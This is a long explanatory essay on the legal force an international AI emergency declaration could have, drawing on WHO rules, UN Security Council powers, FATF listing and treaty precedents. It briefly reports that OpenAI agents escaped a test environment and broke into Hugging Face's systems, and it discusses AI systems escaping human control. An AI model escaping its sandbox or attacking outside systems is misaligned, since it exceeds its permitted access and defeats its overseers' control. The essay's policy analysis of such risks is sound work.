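# What an international AI emergency declaration could legally compel or recommend

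## What is an international AI emergency declaration, and does one exist?

An international AI emergency declaration would be a formal finding by an international body that an event involving artificial intelligence threatens several countries and needs a joint response. The event might be a wave of automated cyberattacks, a failure that spreads through banks or power grids relying on the same AI system, or a system that its operators can no longer control. Nobody has made such a declaration, and no treaty sets out how to make one. The idea has a growing number of advocates, and many of them start from the precedent of the World Health Organization (WHO), which can declare a global health emergency.

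A declaration has three parts, which the law treats separately. The first is the finding, in which someone with authority states that an emergency exists. The second is the set of measures attached to it, such as a request that governments share what they know, that a company limit the use of a model, or that developers pause training new ones. The third is the legal force of those measures, meaning whether a government that ignores them breaks the law.

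International bodies mostly don't gain powers by declaring an emergency, as national governments normally do. An international organisation may have full authority to find that an emergency exists but no authority to make anyone act on that finding.

A recommendation from an international body is advice that states may lawfully decline to follow, while a binding decision is one that the body's member states have a legal duty to carry out. Even then, a company in California or Hangzhou generally has to obey only once its own government turns the decision into an order under national law. A unilateral measure is a restriction that one state imposes on its own authority, whether or not an international body advised it.

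As of December 2026, no international body has a mandate to declare an AI emergency. The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, a scientific panel to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, but neither has this power. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider institutions through which states have sought shared rules, including the UN, the OECD, the EU, ASEAN and the G20. They judge that none yet seems well suited to handling a global AI crisis, because most lack enforcement powers and the UN also lacks speed and technical skill. Political will is limited too. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the United States opposed any new global structure to constrain the technology, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026)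 reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

### The WHO template

A declaration of this kind already works, to some extent, in health. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the treaty rules by which states report outbreaks and the WHO declares health emergencies. The WHO's Director-General consults the country where the outbreak is happening and takes advice from a committee of experts, but decides alone, even if that country objects. The event has to be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher tier, the pandemic emergency, whose criteria include a high risk that health systems will be unable to cope.

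The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which can range from checks on travel history to quarantine or refusal of entry. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The treaty defines them as "non-binding advice", and a proposal to delete that wording failed during the recent amendment talks. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) treats WHO recommendations as a benchmark for national measures, and notes that the IHR contain no mechanism for monitoring whether anyone follows the recommendations.

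Article 43 also lets states go further than the advice, provided their health measures are based on scientific principles and the available evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. A government whose extra measures turn back travellers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can then ask the government to reconsider but cannot compel it to. An AI emergency could also produce many excess measures, which are unilateral measures that go beyond what the international body recommended.

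The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda shows how an emergency declaration can precede formal recommendations. The Director-General declared the emergency on 17 May, in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and placed the outbreak below the pandemic tier. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, as WHO (2026) acknowledged three days later. The declaration came with advice against closing borders, according to the Associated Press's *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda*. WHO issued the formal temporary recommendations on 22 May, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). That five-day interval was quick for a virus but would be slow for a software-speed attack.

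### Proposals to copy it

The closest thing to a blueprint for an AI emergency declaration comes from Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore. Truby's TIME article, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, threatens severe harm across borders, and is more than any one country can cope with. Truby includes events in which AI is only a suspected cause, or one of several plausible ones, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof of AI's involvement might come late or never.

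This test is stricter than the WHO's in one respect. A health emergency requires a risk to other states and a potential need for coordination, but not proof that a country has run out of capacity. Truby's third condition resembles the test for a pandemic emergency, the WHO's upper tier. A body that applied it literally could spend its first hours arguing about whether the United States, for instance, might manage alone.

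Truby builds a playbook around the definition. Governments would agree on triggers and a severity scale in advance, so that officials know when a routine incident becomes an international alert. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, examines that question in detail. Governments would also name a global coordinator who can quickly convene technical experts, police and disaster specialists. They would link their reporting systems so that countries and companies can exchange essential information in minutes, and prepare authenticated ways of reaching the public, such as radio, for when people can't trust their screens. The playbook also needs a list of measures for containing the emergency and keeping services going, such as slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Each government would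 keep a national emergency contact point open around the clock and check whether its existing emergency powers cover AI infrastructure.

Truby would place the system in the UN, arguing that an AI emergency will not stay within alliances and that the UN includes countries that have no advanced AI capacity and would need technical help. Extraordinary powers over networks that billions of people use also have to be lawful, proportionate and open to review, and Truby expects a UN mechanism to provide legitimacy and restraint. Truby sees no need for a new "super agency" because governments already have the legal tools and only have to agree on how and when to use them.

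That last claim is doubtful. Truby's precedents are the IHR, the treaties on rapid notification of nuclear accidents, the agreements that clear legal obstacles to emergency satellite equipment, and the round-the-clock police contacts set up under cybercrime conventions. These arrangements help governments warn one another, coordinate and let assistance in. None of them empowers an international body to order a computer service on a state's territory to slow down or stop. The article supplies a finding and a list of measures but leaves their legal force open. A second TIME article by Truby proposes more drastic measures, so it matters more whether a state could refuse them. According to the summary in the Centre for International Law, NUS's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, it calls for a UN-backed framework with shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for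 communication and containment, in case a system far more capable than people escapes human control.

Other proposals differ mainly in how much new machinery they would create. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues for an international AI agency. Chatham House suggests a much smaller step, in which the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents and activate them without waiting for a treaty.

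In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Ngaire Woods (2026) argues that the world cannot wait for a treaty on AI safety or a new global regulator. She proposes that the G20, the forum of the largest economies, immediately set up expert groups on cyberattacks and biological threats. Her model is the G7's finance officials, who handle financial crises faster because they already know each other. The experts would then work out basic rules for sharing information and managing a crisis, perhaps with an existing international organisation as host, so that firms and researchers as well as governments could report a danger. Woods also cites the IHR, but for a different feature, a channel through which a country can report an outbreak without fear of reprisal. Her plan does not include a power to declare an emergency.

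Willing governments could start on the G20 plan next month. Britain, which takes over the G20 in 2027, has already promised to put the control of AI at the heart of its discussions, as Borenstein and Peltz reported. The plan's weakness is that the United States or China might stay out. Woods says the others should go ahead anyway, which is sensible for early warning because a partial network is better than none. But for measures that have to change what a leading AI company does, the group would lack the governments with the most direct authority over the companies. The UN includes both countries, along with everybody else, but its broad membership makes it slower.

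### What there is to control, and who controls it

Which measures make sense depends on what there is to stop and who can stop it. An AI model is a very large collection of learned numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. During deployment, the developer makes the trained model available to users. Frontier models are those among the most capable at a given time.

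Both stages use computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and frontier models require so many that developers need data centres full of specialised chips. Deployment also needs chips, because each answer takes further calculation.

Private companies hold most of these controls. Wilkinson and colleagues name Google and OpenAI as model builders, Nvidia and TSMC as chip suppliers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers. They write that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI development. Governments have authority over anything on their territory, but many have little practice in using it over AI. Woods observes that China oversees AI servers and data centres, while most other governments do not. Regulators also tend to lack the computing resources,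 expertise and legal authority to examine a company's model themselves, so in an emergency they would begin by asking the company what is happening.

Hardware is easier to control than model weights. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, and customs can stop shipments. Data centres can be traced by their location and electricity use. A developer can halt a training run or cut users off from a model that runs on its own servers. But weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model has published that file for anyone to download, and no one can recall the copies. A developer that keeps its weights private can shut the model down only as long as the weights stay secret.

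### An invented test case: stolen weights

Suppose a company in the United States has trained a frontier model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and allows only a few vetted customers to use it. Thieves copy the weights. Within a week, copies are running on rented servers in three countries: a close American ally, an American rival, and a country with a large data centre but no agency that deals with AI. Break-ins then start at hospitals and payment systems in a dozen other countries. The victims see an unusually skilled intruder but cannot tell whether it is a person or a machine.

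The case is fictional, but at least one real model has the capability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted it to authorised users. Woods warned the same month that such capabilities would probably spread and that few controls stop malicious actors from obtaining models.

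The company can shut down its own service, but this won't stop the copies. It can also tell investigators how the model behaves and what traces it leaves, if it chooses to or a law requires it. Each of the three host governments may be able to order the data centre on its soil to switch off the servers, if it can find them and has a law that allows it. If only two act, the thieves still have a working copy and can rent more machines elsewhere.

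This would qualify almost at once under criteria modelled on the WHO's, because it is extraordinary, endangers other states and calls for coordination. It probably also meets Truby's definition, including the strict condition about capacity, mainly because of limits on legal authority. The United States may have all the engineers it needs, but it has no lawful authority over a data centre in a rival's territory, and no single government has authority over all three.

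## Would a declaration by an existing international body be binding?

The UN Security Council is the only existing body that could order all three host governments in the stolen-weights case to switch off the servers in their territory. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including those that disagree or have no seat on the Council. The General Assembly and the Secretary-General could also announce an AI emergency, but they could only recommend a response.

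### How the Security Council makes a binding decision

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures against a threat to peace. The Council first finds, under Article 39, that such a threat exists. In an AI emergency, this finding would be the declaration. Article 39 then lets the Council either recommend a response or decide on one, so the finding alone doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

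The Council uses Article 41 to compel action without armed force. The article's open-ended list of measures includes a full or partial break in economic relations and the interruption of postal, radio and other communications. The Council created a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, and the tribunal's appeals judges later held that Article 41 covered this, although the article doesn't mention courts. An order to switch off certain servers, or to stop renting computing power to a certain group, is much closer to the listed examples than a tribunal is.

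UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so they have a legal duty to comply. Under Article 103, that duty prevails over any other treaty, so a government could not cite a trade agreement to justify keeping servers running after the Council ordered them shut down.

A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). An abstention doesn't count as a veto. The Charter requires a country to abstain when the Council tries to settle a dispute to which that country is a party, but this rule doesn't extend to Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore vote on a measure aimed at one of its own companies or data centres.

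Whether a UN Security Council resolution binds states depends largely on its verbs. States generally have to comply when the Council "decides" that they "shall" do something, but wording such as "urges" or "calls upon" usually doesn't oblige them to act. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised in 1971 that one has to examine a resolution's wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter articles it invokes before concluding that it binds.

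The Council can name a company or a person, as it does in its sanctions lists, but it relies on national law to enforce its measures against them. In the United States, the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the President carry out Article 41 measures by regulating dealings with foreign countries and people. The Act would not obviously cover a training run by an American company on American soil. The US government would have to find another legal power to regulate that run, even after voting for the resolution.

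### What the Council has ordered, and what it has only urged

Most Chapter VII resolutions deal with a particular country or conflict. An AI emergency would probably need a broader one, since nobody can predict where copies of a model will turn up. The Council has imposed such broad duties at least twice.

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and stop anyone on its territory from providing them with funds or financial services. States also had to take steps to prevent attacks, including by giving other states early warning. The resolution has no end date, and it set up the counter-terrorism machinery that the Council still uses, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) noted on the 25th anniversary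 of the attacks. Large parts of it would serve as a first draft for the stolen-weights case if "computing power" replaced "funds". States would then have to find and freeze the thieves' accounts and forbid every data centre to rent to them.

Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is a better precedent for acting before an attack. The Council was worried that terrorists and smugglers would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It ordered all states to outlaw any attempt by non-state groups to make or acquire such weapons. It also required states to control the related materials and technology, including at the border. The exposure of a Pakistani scientist's nuclear smuggling network had increased concern that year, but the duties are general and cover dangers that have yet to appear.

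Critics of both resolutions complained that the Council was legislating for the world. In the 2004 debates, India and Pakistan questioned whether fifteen governments should bind all the others to rules that would normally require a treaty. I doubt this objection would stop an emergency resolution lasting a few weeks, but it would carry weight against permanent rules on frontier models.

Enforcement is the weaker side of this approach. The committee that oversees resolution 1540 collects reports and offers help, but cannot punish a state that does nothing. The resolution also calls only for "appropriate effective" laws, which leaves the details to each government. An AI resolution drafted the same way would let each of 193 governments decide what counts as a dangerous model.

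Resolution 2177, on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, was very different. The Security Council adopted it in September 2014, about six weeks after the WHO had declared an emergency. The Council determined that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, using the language of Article 39 even though no army or armed group had caused the threat. But it did not invoke Chapter VII or order anything. It called on states to lift travel and border restrictions that were isolating the affected countries, and urged them to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations, which remained non-binding.

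The Security Council could have gone further, as it did over Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. On 27 September, the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, approved a timetable for destroying Syria's arsenal. That same evening, the Security Council adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to comply with it. This is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because the Security Council has no engineers to write such technical measures itself. It worked because the United States and Russia had agreed on the substance two weeks earlier.

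Without such a deal, the Council can be very slow. It passed its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO's declaration. A dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention the WHO had delayed it for much of the spring.

### Could an AI event count as a threat to the peace?

The Council has wide legal discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The Charter doesn't define the term, and the Council has applied it to civil wars, terrorism, weapons smuggling and a disease outbreak. No court routinely reviews its findings. The Council could easily treat a wave of automated attacks on hospitals and payment systems as such a threat. The stolen-weights case involves criminals, which brings it close to what resolution 1373 covers.

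An accident is harder for the Security Council to address, because there may be nobody to sanction. If a system has escaped its operators' control, or a faulty update has taken down power grids in several countries, the closest comparison is the Council's response to Ebola. A pause on training is harder still, since the Council would be acting against something that hasn't happened. Resolution 1540 suggests that it can do this, but that resolution dealt with weapons that almost every government already wanted to keep from terrorists, and there is no similar agreement about frontier models.

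Truby wants a declaration to be possible when AI is only a suspected cause. Article 39 does not rule this out, because it sets no standard of evidence, but acting on suspicion risks blaming the wrong party. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council unanimously condemned the Basque group ETA for the attack, which Islamist militants had carried out. A similar mistake about AI could direct a binding order at the wrong company or country, so a first resolution would do better to describe the servers and software to be contained and leave blame for later.

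### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council has discussed AI for several years without making any decisions. Britain held the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At a further debate in September 2025, David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

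In September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a "summer of incidents" before the meeting. The first it lists took place in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days.

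Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first and asked for the most. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* proposed that developers of frontier models should need a licence and liability insurance, and should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. It also called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. Bengio told the Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" that none of its members could contain alone. That statement resembles a declaration of emergency and nearly matches Truby's definition, but it has no legal effect because Bengio was a briefer, and only the Council's members can make a finding under Article 39.

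Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements. His leading example was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). He also argued that the risks were serious enough for the UN Security Council to address, not only ministries of technology or the economy. Borenstein and Peltz add that he asked countries to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing them.

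Part of the bioweapons proposal is already law. Resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons for the states that have joined it. Neither text requires governments to make AI developers test whether their models would help someone make these weapons. A short Chapter VII resolution could add that duty, and it looks like the easiest of the briefers' proposals to draft.

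Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less specific. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that international cooperation would be needed, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reported that Altman also told the Council OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. That promise covers only OpenAI's conduct, and no other company has to match it.

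Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, called for a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI. Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war-fighting and sovereignty falls "squarely within the purview of the Council" and that members should not wait for a collapse before preparing defences, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

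China's representative, Fu Cong, supported shared governance and public oversight of technology companies, and warned against "digital hegemony", meaning the use of a lead in AI to dominate others. China also asked for more open-source cooperation, which makes its position harder to predict. It might vote to regulate American laboratories but resist an order restricting open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese.

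The United States rejected the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". President Trump had taken the same position the day before. The US veto therefore rules out, for now, any resolution that would license frontier developers or set up a permanent regulator.

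How the United States would vote in a real emergency remains uncertain. Washington might well sponsor an order to hunt down stolen copies of an American model, since the order would target criminals and protect an American company without creating a governance structure. It would be far less likely to accept a resolution requiring an American company to suspend its own model. China would have similar reasons to block an order that named a data centre on its territory. The Security Council is therefore most useful against an outsider whom no permanent member wants to protect, and weakest when a leading developer is the source of the danger, as in the situation Bengio described.

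By early December 2026 the Security Council had still not adopted a resolution on AI emergencies. It had set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, and it held an open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), published that day, reports that around 100 countries had tried and failed to open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty in Geneva the week before. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, again urged nations to unite behind the principle of human control, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States and China have discussed a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. If they agreed on more than notification, the Council could make their agreement binding on all other countries, as it did with the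 agreement over Syria.

### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General

When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter, but its resolutions do not bind UN members except on internal matters such as the UN budget. Every member has a vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Five days later, the Assembly passed its own resolution, with 141 votes in favour, demanding that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not.

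An Assembly vote on AI would show how many governments regard an event as an emergency. Some governments already support a general principle. In September 2026, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. But most of the countries in an Assembly majority would not be hosts to the leading developers.

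The Secretary-General could act faster because no vote is needed. Article 99 of the Charter lets them bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Council's attention. António Guterres did this over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the resolution that followed. Secretaries-General can also mobilise people and money. In September 2014 Ban Ki-moon set up a UN mission to coordinate the Ebola response, and the mission was more useful in practice than much of what the Council said about the epidemic.

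Guterres has tried to turn this informal role into a standing one. He proposed "emergency platforms" in 2021 and set out the details in a 2023 policy brief. In a shock that affected several regions and sectors at once, the Secretary-General would have authority to convene governments, UN agencies, companies and experts without first asking permission. One of the brief's examples was large-scale disruptive activity in cyberspace, so a serious AI incident would fit. Participants would make commitments and report on whether they kept them. A platform would last for a fixed period and have no power to give orders.

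Some governments objected even to this because they worried about sovereignty and about who would decide that a shock had occurred. The Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in 2024, recognised the need for a better-coordinated response to global shocks but gave the Secretary-General no new authority. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor would have to revive the idea. It remains the nearest thing in the UN to an emergency procedure for AI, and it would not need a treaty.

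The two newer AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, have narrower jobs, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI. It asked the panel for assessments that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. The panel can still issue warnings. Aguirre recounts that in September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Since the panel can publish warnings, it could also publish a finding of emergency if the Assembly asked it to, and its scientific standing might make that finding more credible than a vote among diplomats.

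According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Council on 24 November that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems. He also said they should work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. That work remains to be done, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a government or a company to stop.

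### How a non-binding declaration could still change legal duties

States already have some duties towards their neighbours, and a declaration can affect what those duties require. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949, reasoning that it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The Court did not find that Albania had laid them.

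Knowledge would matter in the same way in the stolen-weights case. Before any declaration, the government of a country with an infected data centre could say it didn't know about the infection. It could no longer say so once an international body had announced an emergency and passed on the addresses of the servers. The declaration would make inaction much harder to defend, even though it wouldn't order the government to act.

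The ICJ developed the duty to prevent harm in its unanimous July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under customary law, which binds states without a treaty, each state must use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make a serious effort, including by regulating private companies, but is not automatically at fault if harm still occurs. How much it must do depends on the scientific evidence, the seriousness of the risk, the state's capabilities and the relevant international standards, some of which may come from texts that are not treaties.

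Applied to AI, this reasoning would give a non-binding declaration considerable weight. The finding would be evidence that the risk was serious, and the recommended measures would be evidence of what a diligent government does. A state that ignored them would need to explain what it did instead. Because the duty depends on a state's capabilities, the country with a large data centre and no AI agency would have to do less than the United States. That is fair, but it makes the duty weakest where the thieves would prefer to operate.

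The opinion concerned the environment and the climate, and it is disputed whether its reasoning carries over to harm done through computers, such as the hacking of a payment system. France and Germany have said that a comparable duty exists for such harm, while Britain and Israel have questioned whether states' practice yet supports a binding rule. Any such duty would also be hard to enforce. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has given the general consent that would let other countries sue them there. Its advisory opinions are not binding. The duty would probably have most of its effect inside governments, where a legal adviser could warn a minister that doing nothing now carries a risk.

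A declaration can have automatic effects if a law or contract already ties consequences to it. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, tied payments to WHO figures on deaths and the spread of disease. In 2020 they paid out about $196 million to poor countries for COVID-19. The WHO had no power to order those payments, but investors had agreed in advance to lose the money if its figures crossed set thresholds. Critics complained that the conditions were so demanding that the money came too late.

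AI contracts and national laws could work the same way. A cloud provider's terms could allow it to suspend a customer running a model named in an emergency declaration, and a developer's licence could require business users to install an urgent fix. A national statute could activate emergency powers on the day of a declaration, so officials would not have to argue about whether the legal threshold had been met. These clauses would turn a non-binding declaration into an enforceable obligation, at least for the contracting parties or the companies subject to the statute.

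Attaching more consequences to a declaration increases the pressure not to make one. In June 2019 the WHO's expert committee decided against declaring an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its acting chair explained that a declaration might bring travel and trade restrictions while adding little to the response. The WHO declared the emergency a month later. An AI body whose declaration could shut down a company's main product overnight would hesitate for the same reason, and the lobbyists opposing a declaration would be better funded.

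### Could a list do the work of an order?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a body can change private behaviour without binding anyone. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes recommendations, sends experts to assess how well countries follow them, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix the problems under monitoring. FATF calls on other countries to protect themselves against those on the "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea.

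The lists take effect through banks. National regulators expect banks to check customers from a listed country more carefully, and Britain wrote the lists directly into its money-laundering regulations in January 2024. The checks cost money and a mistake can bring a large fine, so some banks charge more or leave. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. No treaty obliges a government to obey the FATF, but few finance ministers would ignore a loss that large.

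An AI emergency body could try something similar with data centres by publishing a list of hosts that had refused to remove the stolen copies. Cloud companies might stop exchanging traffic with those hosts, chip suppliers might hold back spare parts, and insurers might cancel the hosts' cover. Each firm would be protecting itself from lawsuits and its own regulator. This could put real pressure on the country with the large data centre and no AI agency, because that country depends on foreign suppliers.

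The comparison fails partly because FATF listing is too slow. The FATF normally spends a year or more on assessment and negotiation before it lists a country, and the economic damage then builds over months. The thieves in the test case could move to another host in an afternoon.

An AI list modelled on the FATF's would also fail because it would lack the backing that makes the FATF's lists effective. Banks take those lists seriously because they need access to dollars and to the financial centres of the governments that run the FATF, above all the United States. The United States has a comparable position in AI through its chip and cloud companies, but it opposes the kind of international structure that would draw up the list. If American regulators ignored the list, it would lose most of its force. An AI body would also need to be able to list the United States and China, and the FATF has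 never grey-listed either, though it has grey-listed members as large as Turkey and South Africa.

Finally, a bank that loses its foreign partners can no longer do much of its business, but the holder of a stolen model can keep running it as long as they have chips and electricity, even if no one else will deal with them.

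## How could a treaty make emergency measures binding in advance?

A treaty could settle in advance what each state must do once someone declares an AI emergency, so nobody would need to win a Security Council vote during an attack. Governments have already made such commitments on disease, the ozone layer and oil. The clauses differ in who votes and what happens to a state that disagrees.

### Opt-out rules in health

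An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it, which can take years. An opt-out rule instead binds every member state that does not object by a deadline. The WHO has had one since its founding. Article 21 of its constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations on five subjects, including measures to stop disease spreading between countries. Under Article 22, these come into force for all members except those that notify the Director-General of a rejection or reservation in time. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can adopt regulations, although in practice the Assembly seeks consensus on the International Health Regulations (IHR).

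The Assembly used this procedure on 1 June 2024 for the amendments that created the pandemic emergency tier. Most governments had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amendments took effect two months later. The United States rejected them on 18 July. It had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but silence would still have counted as consent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the wording was vague and threatened American sovereignty. The earlier version of the IHR continued to apply to the United States.

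An AI body with this power could bind the many governments that have no strong view, but a government that objected could opt out by letter. The procedure is also slow, and in this case took more than fifteen months from adoption to entry into force. It therefore suits standing rules, such as a duty to have a law that lets officials switch off a data centre, better than an order about a particular model. States would first have to create the power by treaty, because the WHO's five subjects don't include AI and no other organisation has a comparable power over it.

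### The attempt to make WHO advice binding

In the same negotiations, governments considered whether to make the WHO's emergency advice itself binding. Their working group reviewed more than 300 proposed amendments between 2022 and 2024. One would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of temporary recommendations. Another, a new Article 13A, would have had states "undertake to follow WHO's recommendations" in their international response. A change to Article 42 would have required states to carry out recommended measures without delay.

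By April 2024 the working group's draft had dropped all three. Governments went further in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, by specifying that the WHO's secretariat has no authority to make them impose lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants a binding AI declaration. Governments refused just after a pandemic had killed millions of people, and in a field where they have cooperated for generations. But the proposals would have committed states to follow whatever the Director-General later advised. States have accepted binding decisions more readily when they could see in advance the most a decision might require of them.

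### Majority decisions on ozone and drugs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Proposals must circulate six months before the meeting, and the parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

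The parties have tightened the limits several times since 1990, always by consensus. The threat of a vote probably helps, because a lone holdout can be outvoted and so has little bargaining power. But the parties can do this only for chemicals on the treaty's lists. Hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but barely affect the ozone layer, were not listed, so governments needed the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to phase them down, and it binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty built this way could let a majority lower an existing limit on training, but it would need new consent from each state to regulate something new.

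In the United States, such a vote can lead to binding rules for companies without a new vote in Congress. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the domestic phase-out of a chemical when the Protocol's schedule becomes faster. But where Congress had given no such instruction, a federal appeals court in 2006 refused to enforce a decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court treated the decision as a political commitment rather than domestic law.

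Drug control works faster and is closer to what the stolen-weights case needs. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a UN commission of 53 states can add a substance to the controlled lists by majority vote, following a WHO recommendation. The decision takes effect for each party on the day that party receives notice of it. A party can ask for a review within 90 days but has to comply in the meantime. Votes can be close, as in December 2020, when the commission relaxed the controls on cannabis by 27 votes to 25.

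A similar commission could list a stolen model, making it illegal to host a copy in any member state from the day the notice arrived. The treaty would already define what listing entails, so the commission would only have to decide whether to list the model. Investigators would still need a way to recognise copies that the thieves had altered.

### The oil trigger

Sixteen countries, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, signed an oil-sharing treaty in November 1974, a year after Arab producers had cut supplies. The treaty created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and set out emergency measures that need no vote to start. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), as amended that February, requires each member to hold reserves worth 90 days of net oil imports and to keep a programme ready for cutting consumption.

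The measures take effect when the group loses, or is expected to lose, oil equal to at least 7 percent of its normal consumption. Every member then has to cut its own consumption by 7 percent, and countries with more than their share of oil have to supply those with less. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the compulsory cut rises to 10 percent. Under a separate rule, a single country whose consumption would fall by more than 7 percent absorbs the first 7 percent, and the others make up the rest.

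Suppose the members normally use 40 million barrels a day and a war removes 4 million, a loss of 10 percent. Each member cuts consumption by 7 percent, which brings the total to 37.2 million. Wells and imports provide only 36 million, so the remaining 1.2 million has to come from reserves. The amount each country contributes depends on its share of the group's required reserves.

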